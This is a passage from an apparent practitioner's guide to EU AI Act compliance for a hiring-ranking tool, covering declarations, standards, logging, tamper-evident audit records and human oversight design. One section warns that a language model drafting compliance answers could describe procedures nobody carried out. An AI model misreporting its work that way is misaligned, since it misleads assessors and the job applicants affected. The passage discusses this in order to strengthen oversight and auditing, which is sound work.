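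Surveillance also changes the provider's incentives. A company under Annex VII knows that the notified body will return to check whether staff still follow the approved procedures, and the company must report planned changes to those procedures in advance. Under Annex VI, Article 17 still applies after launch, but the quality management system can deteriorate unnoticed because no one is scheduled to check it.

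Annex VII would do much less for human oversight in the workplace. It gives the notified body access to the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, but no equivalent access to the employer's offices. If the Commission moved employment systems to Annex VII, the notified body might insist on more realistic tests of the override function, but it would not ordinarily see whether recruiters with 800 applications a day ever use it.

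### Declaration, marking, registration and the ten-year file

Once the findings are closed, the software company draws up the EU declaration of conformity under Article 47. Annex V lists its contents:

- the system's name, type and any other reference that identifies it;
- the name and address of the provider or its authorised representative;
- a statement that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility;
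- a statement that the system conforms to the AI Act and to any other EU law that requires such a declaration;
- where the system processes personal data, a statement that it complies with EU data protection law;
- the harmonised standards or common specifications used;
- where a notified body took part, its name and number, the procedure and the certificate;
- the place and date, and the signatory's name, function and signature.

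The signatory of the declaration vouches for compliance with data protection law as well as the Act, but the Annex VI procedure only checks the system against Section 2 and the quality management system against Article 17. Vouching for data protection compliance is serious for a tool that processes 200,000 applications a year, so the company should have a data protection review on file before anyone signs. By drawing up the declaration, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance with Section 2 (Article 47(4)), and a false declaration can lead to fines.

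The company then affixes the CE marking under Article 48. For software, the marking can be digital if users can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code. Where a notified body is responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. A CE marking without a number on an AI system that falls only under Annex III therefore means that the provider carried out the assessment itself.

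Article 49 also requires the provider to register itself and the system in the EU database before the sale. The entry for the ranking tool will include its intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use. A rejected applicant can therefore read what the company told recruiters about overseeing the tool, but not the technical documentation or the assessment report. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, and entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public part of the database.

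The ten-year retention period under Article 18 starts when the system goes on the market or into service. If the ranking tool is first sold in January 2028, the company must keep its documents available to authorities until January 2038. By then it will probably have replaced the model many times and lost most of the people who built it, so it also needs to keep what others would need to interpret the documents, such as the test data, the version history and the software that opens the files. Under Article 18, member states determine how the documents remain available if a provider goes bankrupt or stops operating.

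### Lighter rules for smaller firms

Under Article 11(1), small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, may provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission must supply. Broadly, these are firms with fewer than 250 staff and no more than €50 million in turnover. In 2026, lawmakers extended this option to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and no more than €150 million in turnover. Recital 6 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that small mid-caps face administrative burdens similar to those of smaller firms and should not have to meet the full rules for large enterprises as soon as they outgrow the smaller category.

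Article 17(2) makes the quality management system proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation. A company of eight people can write its incident procedure on one page and give one person several of the thirteen responsibilities. Article 63 also allows certain small firms to comply with some elements of the system in a simplified way, which Commission guidelines are to specify. In the 2024 text, only microenterprises with fewer than ten staff qualify.

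None of this lowers the standard for the product. Article 17(2) preserves the degree of rigour and level of protection needed for compliance, and Article 63(2) expressly preserves the requirements on logging and human oversight. A small provider still carries out points 2, 3 and 4. Its file will be shorter, but it has fewer people to choose from for an assessor who did not build the system.

### The first harmonised standard

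One AI Act standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management systems, already has legal effect. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced this five days later.

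The standard gives requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it applies to organisations in any sector that provide AI systems and is part of a wider suite still in development. The standard addresses Article 17, which the draft was meant to cover comprehensively, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. This makes point 2 of Annex VI considerably easier for the software company, because the assessor can compare its procedures with detailed clauses instead of thirteen brief legal phrases. Its use is voluntary, but if the company's procedures match the standard, the company is presumed to conform with Article 17 as far as the standard covers it.

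The presumption does not extend to Articles 12 and 14, although the standard touches on the subjects of both. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a notice about the work of the consumer organisation ANEC, lists human oversight among the topics the standard addresses. But a quality management standard concerns how a company organises its work. The software company could follow a sound procedure for designing oversight and still produce a tool that loses overrides. It would then be presumed to comply with Article 17 while breaching Article 14.

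Some publicity has blurred this distinction. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a 23 July release from the British standards body, says the standard provides a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, without limiting this to Article 17. The standard gave no presumption at all on that date, because its reference did not appear in the Official Journal until October. A harmonised standard normally has an Annex ZA, which matches its clauses to the legal provisions they support. A buyer who hears that a provider "follows the AI Act standard" should check that annex before drawing any conclusion about the product.

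Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems published in 2023. The European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and the aim of its management system differ fundamentally from the Act's. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including commercial ones, whereas the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If recruiters reject good candidates on the tool's advice but the employer stays satisfied, the software company may see little risk to its own objectives, even though the candidates were harmed. Companies can reuse much of their ISO paperwork, such as training records and document controls, but they need to redo the risk assessment from the point of view of the people affected. The certificate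 gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

For Articles 12 and 14, providers must wait for further standards or rely on their own criteria. In its reply to an inquiry in February 2026, the European Commission wrote that it was not planning common specifications at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The reply also describes the checklist the Commission will use to review draft standards. One criterion is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not an economic operator or its competence or resources. If the Commission applies this criterion strictly, the future standard on oversight could specify how an override function must work, but probably not how many applications a recruiter can review in an hour.

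### The dispute over how the standards are made

The inquiry arose from a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The group argued that AI standards have legal effects and can affect fundamental rights, so drafting them should be as open as lawmaking. It wanted the public to know which companies employ the experts on the drafting committee, which clients the consultants represent, and what the committee's minutes and working documents contain. It also argued that a few large companies dominate the work.

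The complaint has a solid legal basis for finished standards. In 2016 the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in their disclosure. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the same applies to drafts and minutes, and called for a meeting with the Commission about its legal powers.

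The European Commission opposed disclosure before publication in the Official Journal, arguing that a draft has no legal effect until then and that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said it could not name the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. It said seven of its officials follow the committee as observers without taking part in the drafting, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The reviewers found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fit together. Parliament and member states can also formally object to a standard after publication.

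The Commission answered the charge of industry dominance by citing a questionnaire from the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, which showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a count of members does not measure who writes the text, and "independents" may include the consultants whose clients the complainant wanted identified. The Commission also conceded that it has no official statistics. In the Commission's favour, the working group that developed EN 18286 has a convenor from Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms. Trade unions and consumer organisations also take an active part.

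The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still stressed the importance of transparency and suggested how the Commission could encourage more of it. The office's news release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), gave these suggestions more prominence than the finding of no maladministration.

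The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, and EN 18286 has met the Commission's test for this since October. A small provider, a buyer or a job applicant should therefore be able to request the text from the Commission. The minutes that might explain why the committee chose a particular requirement remain closed. Once the oversight standard is published, an authority may have to interpret an ambiguous clause without knowing what its drafters intended or who employed them.

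### Software that checks the file

Software can already do part of the examination under point 3. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a provider's answers to a compliance questionnaire, identifies gaps in accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight, and proposes remedies. The system first uses fixed rules to search for telltale phrases. It then uses a language model to interpret ambiguous answers and, after that, to check whether another answer resolves an apparent gap.

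The team, all from the travel technology company Amadeus, tested it on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. The system had an F1 score of 0.831, against 0.533 for the best alternative. F1 combines the share of reported gaps that are real with the share of real gaps that are reported, and a perfect score is 1. This is a clear improvement, but on a small sample. A company could reasonably use such a tool to find gaps in a draft file, provided that a person also looks for the ones it misses.

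The software's best result was a perfect 1.00 on log retention, which it checks by comparing the period a provider states with the six-month minimum in Article 19. But Article 19 also requires the period to be appropriate to the system's purpose. If rejected applicants typically complain after eight months, a six-month retention period would pass the software's check but might still be too short. The software also cannot tell whether the provider keeps its logs for the stated period, because it reads only the provider's answers.

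This limit is more serious for human oversight. Driouich and colleagues note that most gaps in oversight appear only when someone evaluates a tested or running system. Their method generally does not report a gap when the answer is reassuring, unless the accompanying note contains phrases such as "partially" or "roadmap". A provider could therefore receive a clean result even if the override function it confidently describes fails in practice. The risk grows if the provider uses a language model to write the answers, since the model can produce a complete and consistent account of a procedure that no one at the company has carried out. Point 4 of Annex VI can guard against this, but only if the assessor compares the text with repositories, test records and the tool itself.

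## Building the logging file

People often confuse three of the Act's duties on records. The system must be able to record events automatically (Article 12). The provider must keep the logs it controls for an appropriate period, normally at least six months (Article 19), and must keep its documents for ten years (Article 18). Logs are not among the documents listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*.

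Logs must be kept for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years, so in 2034 an authority could obtain a full description of how the ranking tool logged its decisions in 2028 but find no logs from that year, without anyone having broken the law. Article 12 requires the tool to be able to record events "over the lifetime of the system", but it does not require anyone to keep each entry that long. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires of them.

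None of the three articles expressly requires anyone to keep logging on. Article 12 concerns what the system can do, and Article 19 concerns logs that already exist. An employer that turned logging off would probably breach its duty to follow the instructions for use, but only if those instructions required it to keep logging on. The software company can avoid the problem by not including an off switch.

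### From the law's purposes to a list of events

Article 12(2), on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, gives no list of events for most systems. It requires logging that can record events relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification (point (a));
- post-market monitoring by the provider (point (b));
- monitoring of the system's operation by the deployer (point (c)).

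"Risk" in point (a) takes its meaning from product safety law. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft European standard on logging, reproduces the definition. In essence, a system presents a risk if it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. A note adds that the provider may not have identified the risk before the sale. For the ranking tool, the most serious risk is that it treats some group of applicants unfairly. A single ranking rarely reveals this, so the tool has to log ordinary rankings as well as errors. To help identify substantial modifications, it should also log changes to the model and its settings, and any use outside its stated purpose, such as ranking existing staff for redundancy.

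For point (b), the company should use its monitoring plan to decide what to log. For the monthly comparison between age groups, a stable reference number for each application would let the employer match log entries with ages it lawfully holds elsewhere, even if the tool never receives the ages. For point (c), the log needs to record what recruiters saw and did, because the employer has to notice if the tool is failing or if its staff are using it badly.

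One set of entries can serve all three purposes. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide, uses a log of individual model outputs to find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, to detect drift (a gradual change in the data or the model's performance) and to monitor operation. It adds separate records of data versions and training runs so that engineers can trace a bad output to the data used to train the model.

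The draft standard also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. This matters for the ranking tool because the most significant thing that can happen to a low-ranked application is that nobody opens it. Ordinary software logs only actions, so the log would contain only the application's score, and a later reader could not tell whether nobody had opened the application or the logging had failed. The tool should therefore log whether anyone opened each application when the vacancy closes, including those nobody opened.

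The company's register of events might look like this:

| Event | Point of Article 12(2) | Reason for logging it |
|---|---|---|
| Application received | (a), (b) | Shows whether the tool could read the whole CV |
| Score and rank produced | (a), (b) | Makes patterns across groups of applicants visible |
| Ranked list shown to a recruiter | (c) | Fixes what the recruiter could see, and in what order |
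| Application opened | (c) | Separates reviewed applications from unread ones |
| Decision entered | (b), (c) | Allows a comparison of decisions with ranks |
| Application closed, opened or not | (a), (c) | Turns a missing review into a positive record |
| Model, CV reader or settings changed | (a) | May be a substantial modification |
| Error, outage or unreadable input | (a), (b), (c) | May explain a wrong score or a missing one |
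| Vacancy set up outside the stated purpose | (a) | May change the intended purpose |

An application that a recruiter reviews produces the first six events. The other three are occasional.

### The longer list for remote biometric identification

Article 12(3) sets a minimum for systems that identify people at a distance, such as the stadium cameras that look for banned fans. The log must be able to record:

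- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked its input;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

The last item is linked to Article 14(5), under which a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this rule if they consider it disproportionate. The Act does not specify whether the log must then name the one officer who checked the match, so it would be prudent to design the system to record that name.

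The draft standard defines operational use as a continuous period during which the system is active and identifying people. On that reading, a five-hour match day is one use, and the log does not need a start and end time for every face. The log should identify the dated version of the database, not just its name. If the club stops someone on Saturday and removes them from the banned list on Monday, the current list will no longer include the entry that the system matched.

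The minimum list does not cover searches that find no match. If 40,000 fans pass the cameras and the system reports 12 matches, the log need only contain the input data for those 12. Such a log does not store the other fans' faces, but an investigator cannot use it to estimate how many banned people the system missed. The list also omits the software version and the similarity score. The provider will probably need to log both, because the general purposes in Article 12(2) still apply to these systems.

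### How the draft standards order the work

The draft standard has the number prEN 18229-1. It would take the software company through roughly these steps:

1. **Decide how much traceability the system needs.** The provider takes the hazardous situations from its risk analysis and answers set questions about each. The first question is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must retain logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.
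2. **Identify the events to log, and keep reassessing them.** The draft has a separate clause on continual reassessment.
3. **Implement the logging.** This step covers storage, retention, protection and privacy.
4. **Match events to purposes.** Separate clauses deal with hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and monitoring by the deployer, and there are further requirements for remote biometric identification.
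5. **Document the result** in the technical documentation and the instructions for use.

The company therefore needs to finish a risk analysis before it can start on the log. The draft refers to another unfinished standard, prEN 18228, for how to do that analysis.

In the draft, traceability means that an authority or the provider can use the logs to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Both checks concern the software, so a log could pass them while containing almost nothing about the recruiters. The company should therefore not treat traceability alone as sufficient for point (c).

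Much of the technical detail is in a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that this standard supplies the technical specification, while the European standard, prEN 18229-1, fits it into the Act and contains the annex through which a presumption of conformity can arise. Because prEN 18229-1 lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, a provider must also follow some of the international text. A company that complied with ISO/IEC 24970 alone would have a respectable logging system but could not claim the presumption through prEN 18229-1.

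ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that national bodies voted on between November 2025 and February 2026, divides the triggers for logging into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. It treats risk as the main guide to what a system should log. It also justifies continual reassessment on the grounds that developers cannot fully know what is worth recording until the system is running. For example, the software company might discover after launch that many recruiters sort applications by date instead of by score. The entry for "ranked list shown" would then be misleading unless the company added the sort order.

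Neither standard is ready to use. prEN 18229-1 entered its enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on the draft, on 28 May 2026. That was more than fifteen months after the due date of 12 February 2025 given in its catalogue entry, and the planned publication date of 30 May 2027 may also slip. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage by early June 2026, according to Smith, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), already uses the name "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but the standard does not seem to have been published by early December.

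This timetable is tight for a launch in January 2028. Even if prEN 18229-1 appears on time, it gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, a step that took three months for the quality management standard. The company would do well to build its log to the drafts now, note which version it used, and set aside time in autumn 2027 to check for differences.

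### A schema for the ranking tool

The ISO/IEC draft suggests that a log entry can include a timestamp, a source identifier, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. The tool can attach these to all its events. Once a recruiter has decided on an application, the tool should be able to combine the relevant events into one record with the following fields (the values are invented):

| Field | Example | Point to watch |
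|---|---|---|
| System version | Ranking model 2.3.1; CV reader 1.8; settings 14 | Must match the versions in the technical documentation |
| Input reference | Application 48213, with a digital fingerprint of the CV file | Points to the CV without copying it |
| Output | Score 41; rank 212 of 260 | Must be what the recruiter saw, before any later recalculation |
| Reviewer | Staff code R-07 | One code per person, with no shared accounts |
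| Time opened | 14 March 2028, 10:02:07, UTC+1 | Needs the time zone |
| Time decided | 14 March 2028, 10:02:48, UTC+1 | Same clock as the time opened |
| Action | Rejected | Must distinguish following the ranking from overriding it |
| Reason | Code 3: lacks required licence | No preselected answer |

The version field has three parts because changing any of the three components can change a score. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to state the system's version, its relation to earlier versions, and the versions of relevant software. If the log and the documentation use different names for these versions, an assessor cannot connect a ranking with the test report for the model that produced it.

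The digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the CV file. Any change to the file changes the code, so the employer can use it to prove which document the tool read. Storing a reference instead of the CV also keeps the entry small and limits the personal data in it. But if the employer deletes CVs after four months and keeps logs for a year, nobody can rerun the older rankings. The two retention periods should match, or the log should include the facts that the tool extracted from the CV, such as years of experience.

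The times show that R-07 decided within 41 seconds of opening the application. R-07 spent at most 41 seconds reading it, and may not have read any of it. Testing is needed to establish how far such records can prove oversight.

If each application generates six events of about one kilobyte each, 200,000 applications a year produce 1.2 million events, or about 1.2 gigabytes of logs. Five years of logs would fit on a cheap memory stick, so the software company's retention period is a legal choice, and it cannot justify deleting its logs after six months by the cost of storing them. Logging can be a burden for other systems, and the ISO/IEC draft warns that it can slow a system down.

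### How long to keep the logs

Article 19 doesn't specify when the six-month retention period starts. If the company counts from each event, it can delete a score from January in July, even though the employer did not reject the applicant until April.

Rejected applicants need the logs if they want to claim discrimination, and EU law leaves the time limits for such claims to the member states. Germany's equal treatment act of 2006 gave applicants two months from the rejection to raise a claim in writing, and then three months to sue. The applicant in the example could therefore have sued in September, two months after the score was deleted, even though the total of about five months seems to fit within the minimum retention period. French law allows five years for employment discrimination claims, starting when the discrimination comes to light, so no fixed retention period is certain to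 cover every case there.

Data protection law favours shorter periods, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as their purpose requires. Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as restated in the European Union's amending regulation, that law still applies in full to data that companies process under the Act. Article 19 even allows data protection law to override the six-month minimum. The general rule against keeping data too long probably does not do this by itself, because the legal duty to keep logs for six months makes keeping them that long necessary. A company that keeps logs beyond the minimum has to justify the extra time.

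Keeping the logs for five years would mean holding identifiable records on about a million applicants, very few of whom will ever sue. Possible claims are a legitimate reason to keep some evidence, but they do not obviously justify keeping all the records on every applicant. The logs also contain personal data about recruiters. A record of when each recruiter opened and decided every application could easily be used to measure staff performance, which is not why the Act requires it.

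A defensible policy would have three parts:

- Keep complete entries until the ordinary deadline for claims in the employer's country has passed, counted from the rejection, and never for less than six months.
- Suspend deletion for any application that is the subject of a complaint.
- After the deadline, remove the details that connect entries with applicants and recruiters, and keep the rest for monitoring trends.

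In a country with a long or open-ended deadline for claims, the company would have to choose a cut-off and accept that it will have no logs for some late claims. If the company classed a lost job opportunity as irreversible harm, the draft European standard would support a longer period, since logs would then have to last until someone could identify and attribute the harm. Removing names may not make the remaining data anonymous. If a vacancy attracted four applicants, the job title and date could be enough to identify each of them.

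Because the software company sells to employers in several countries, the tool needs an adjustable retention period with a locked minimum. An employer that hosts the tool keeps the logs itself. Article 13(3)(f), as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider's instructions for use to describe, where relevant, the mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret logs.

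### What an assessor would expect to find

The logging file should begin with the register of events. For each event, the assessor will want to see the risk or monitoring need that led the company to include it. The register should also list events the company considered and left out. For example, if the tool does not log how far a recruiter scrolls down the list, the company might explain that scrolling data would be intrusive for staff and weak evidence of whether they read anything.

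The schema comes next, with a definition of every field and code. The ISO/IEC draft would require the technical documentation to specify the log's data structures and, where applicable, to explain the accuracy of timestamps and privacy limits on logging. These definitions belong among the documents the provider keeps for ten years. If "action 4" meant "override" until a software update and "withdrawn" afterwards, nobody could interpret the older entries without the earlier definition.

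The file should state who may read, export, change or delete entries, and how long the company keeps them. *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German technology association VDE, summarizes the ISO/IEC draft as allowing outsiders access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. The assessor should compare the written rules with the actual account permissions, because a rule against editing logs offers little protection if every engineer has the database password. The file also needs a procedure for exporting logs to an authority that requests them.

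The assessor needs a test to show that logging survives failures. The assessor could run 1,000 scripted applications through the tool, with a simulated recruiter deciding each one, and disconnect the log database for ten minutes partway through. The tool should write 6,000 events. If the database ends up with only 5,940, the tool kept working while it could not record its actions. The company could make the tool stop ranking when logging fails, or have it store events locally and upload them later. Either can be reasonable, but the ISO/IEC draft would require the documentation to specify how the system handles such failures. The assessor should repeat the test with a full disk, and with the clocks going back in October, when two decisions an hour apart can have the same local time.

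The last item is a trial reconstruction of one past decision. Before the first sale, the assessor has to pick one from a pilot or a realistic test. Someone outside the development team should then use only the logs, the stored CV and the technical documentation to establish:

- which version of the tool ranked the application;
- what information the tool received and what score it gave;
- what the recruiter saw, when they opened the application and when they decided;
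- what they decided and why.

That person should also rerun the archived version of the tool on the same CV. Suppose the log shows a score of 41 and the rerun produces 44. Something probably changed that the log didn't record, such as an update to the CV reader. The assessor would record this as a finding, and the company would add the missing version number. This exercise tests the schema, the retention rules and the documentation together, so it deserves more of the assessor's time than a review of the logging policy.

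### Logs that the company can rewrite

The Act does not require logs to be tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It does not mention logs, and the company's own authorised staff have the easiest access to them. The draft standards go further. CEN-CENELEC's draft has a clause on log protection, and the ISO/IEC draft would require organisations to identify their integrity and confidentiality requirements. That would still leave much of the decision to the provider.

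Suppose a rejected applicant alleges that nobody opened her application, and the software company produces a log entry recording that R-07 opened it for 41 seconds. If an administrator could have added that entry the day before, it is little better evidence than the company's own word. This also hurts the company, because it cannot prove that a genuine entry is genuine.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, grade audit evidence from 0 to 3 by the kind of tampering it would reveal. Unsigned logs held by a provider receive grade 1. An AI system cannot secretly edit them, but the provider or whoever operates the system can. For grade 2, the system signs its records and an outside party holds a regular summary of them. Grade 3 requires the system to run in protected hardware that can prove which code produced each record, so the provider cannot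 invent records.

They developed the scale for AI agents that act with little supervision, and consider a conventional audit sufficient for a model that scores applications for a human decision-maker. The tool's behaviour is indeed simpler to check than an agent's, but the risk of rewritten logs is the same for both because it depends on who controls the database.

Grade 2 would take little work to add to the ranking tool. At the end of each day, the tool would combine the fingerprints of that day's entries into a single short code and send it to an outside party, such as the employer or a timestamping service. If anyone later changed an entry, the recalculated code would no longer match the one sent. The company can reconcile this with data protection by storing personal data separately and calculating the code from fingerprints of the data, so that it can delete the data and keep the fingerprints.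 It should mix a random value into each fingerprint and delete that value along with the data, since someone could otherwise recover a name or a score by trying the likely possibilities.

An auditor who finds an altered log may not report it. In a numerical model by Ghanem and Al-Bander, an audit never detects an operator's rewriting of unsigned logs, but always detects it when the logs are tamper-evident. An internal team then reports only 60% of the detected cases, against 90% for an outside firm. These percentages are assumptions of the model rather than measurements of real teams, but they illustrate how reporting would be the weak point under Annex VI, where the assessor normally works for the provider.

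Tamper-evidence also does not make a log complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a provider of verification services that recorded the contents of 3,413 web addresses. It had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page, and for 74 of these the reading had stopped exactly at the software's size limit. Each record was an accurate, unaltered account of an incomplete reading. Similarly, a sealed log of opened applications would contain no information about the unopened ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose attaching a statement of scope to each important record, giving the population it covers, what it excludes and why, and whether the recording finished. An extract from the ranking tool's log could include the same information in a few lines.

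### Common faults and their signs

Driouich and colleagues include five logging faults in the classification behind their compliance software: missing events, missing fields or broken links between inputs and outputs, too short a retention period, manual or partial capture, and no link to the system version. The table applies these to the ranking tool and adds three from everyday office practice.

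| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Missing events | The employer's recruitment records contain applications that have no closing entry in the log |
| Missing fields or broken links | A score has no application number, or a decision has no matching opening |
| Retention too short | The oldest entry is more recent than the policy allows |
| Manual or partial capture | Entries arrive in batches at the end of the day, or cover only a sample of vacancies |
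| No link to the version | The same CV has two different scores and nobody can explain why |
| Shared accounts | One staff code makes decisions in two offices at the same moment |
| Preselected reasons | Almost every rejection has the first reason on the menu |
| Unsynchronised clocks | Some decisions come before the recruiter opened the application |

Driouich and colleagues attribute most logging faults to design choices that the provider makes before release. The company should run these checks on the log from its pilot, when it can still add a field or change a menu. After launch, it can correct the tool for future applications but cannot recover information that the tool never recorded. Shared accounts and preselected reasons are also hard to detect from documents alone, because the schema and retention policy can be sound even when the log entries describe reviews that nobody carried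 out.

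## Building the human oversight file

A log entry can show that recruiter R-07 had an application open for 41 seconds. Whether R-07 could have spotted a bad ranking in that time depends largely on what the tool displayed and what the software company had disclosed about the tool's weaknesses. The company documents both in the human oversight file.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The design must include appropriate interface tools, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) reports that the Commission's 2021 proposal already required effective oversight.

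Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Work on the file therefore starts from the remaining risks listed in the company's risk management file. Oversight must also address risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. If the instructions tell recruiters to sample low-ranked applications, the company must still plan for a recruiter who interviews the top ten and never opens the rest, because that misuse is predictable.

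Article 14(3) allows two kinds of measure, and a provider may use "either one or both". The provider builds the first kind into the system where technically feasible, for example a warning that the tool could not read part of a CV. It identifies the second kind before the sale and leaves the deployer to carry them out, as with the weekly sample. This choice does not let the company sell a bare list of scores with a page of advice, because a tool without adequate controls would still breach Article 14(1). The measures must also be commensurate with the risks, so a tool that only orders a list needs less oversight than one that sends out rejections.

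### What counts as effective

The wording leaves open how much a provider has to prove. On a narrow reading, "can be overseen" describes the product, so the tool complies if recruiters have the information and controls they need, whether or not they use them. The structure of the Act supports this reading, because the assessment takes place before the sale and Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for assigning competent overseers.

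On a stricter reading, the word "effectively" adds a requirement that oversight achieve its aim, which under Article 14(2) is to reduce risk. A tool with a perfect override button would then fail if competent recruiters, working in the conditions for which the company sells it, still missed most of its serious errors. The file would need trials with people like the real overseers as well as proof that the buttons work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address effective oversight, because the requirement includes what overseers understand and whether they remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system.

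The stricter reading seems better, within limits. A provider should have to show that effective oversight is achievable under stated conditions, but not that every customer achieves it. The conditions matter because some customers may be unable to meet them. Suppose a trial shows that a recruiter needs four minutes to check one application properly. An employer with 800 applications a day would need about 53 hours of checking a day, or nine recruiters each spending six hours on it. If the provider knows that such employers usually have three recruiters, it cannot rely on them to read every application and has to design some other measure.

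Article 14 does not apply until December 2027, so no court has ruled on how good human oversight must be. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, but as of early December 2026 it does not seem to have published any on Article 14. Its draft classification guidelines give little help with this question.

### The draft European standard

The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, still seemed to be a draft in early December 2026, so it gives no presumption of conformity. Logging, transparency and oversight once shared a single draft, prEN 18229-1, which CEN-CENELEC has since narrowed to logging. In March 2026, part 3 was a new project called "Transparency and human oversight", according to CEN-CENELEC's entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. By August the title was just "Human oversight". The German standards body published that draft on 7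 August and took comments until 7 October, according to the CEN-CENELEC entry in its catalogue.

Part 3 may be published with known defects. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for delayed AI drafts. If the enquiry result is positive, the standards bodies can publish without a final vote and leave the comments they received for the next version. If this procedure covers part 3, a provider could be following a clause that commenters have already shown to be unclear.

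The table of contents of the CEN-CENELEC draft supports the stricter reading of "effectively". It has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and on testing for it. Others cover overloaded overseers, how quickly a person must react, and limits on the risk a provider may leave to the deployer's measures. The draft sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The ranking tool would probably combine the first two, since nobody needs to watch it score CVs in real time.

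The draft also sets competency requirements for people who review biometric matches. These may conflict with the Commission's checklist for standards, under which requirements should concern the product rather than anyone's competence. But Article 14(5) itself requires competent reviewers, so a standard could hardly omit the subject.

ISO/IEC also has an international draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which was open for comment until 16 February 2026. It too gives no presumption of conformity.

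### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five things that the people who oversee a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider can scale a measure down if it has a good reason, which belongs in the file. For the ranking tool, the evidence could look like this:

| Article 14(4) | Design feature | Document | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system and monitor it | Warnings about unreadable CVs and unusual shifts in scores | List of known limitations in the instructions for use | Add faulty CVs to a batch and ask trial recruiters what went wrong |
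| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Recruiters judge some applications before they see the score | Training material with examples of wrong rankings | Plant wrong rankings and count how many trial recruiters notice |
| (c) Interpret the output | Reasons beside each score, and bands instead of single points | Explanation of what the score measures and how much it varies | Ask recruiters what a given score means and mark the answers |
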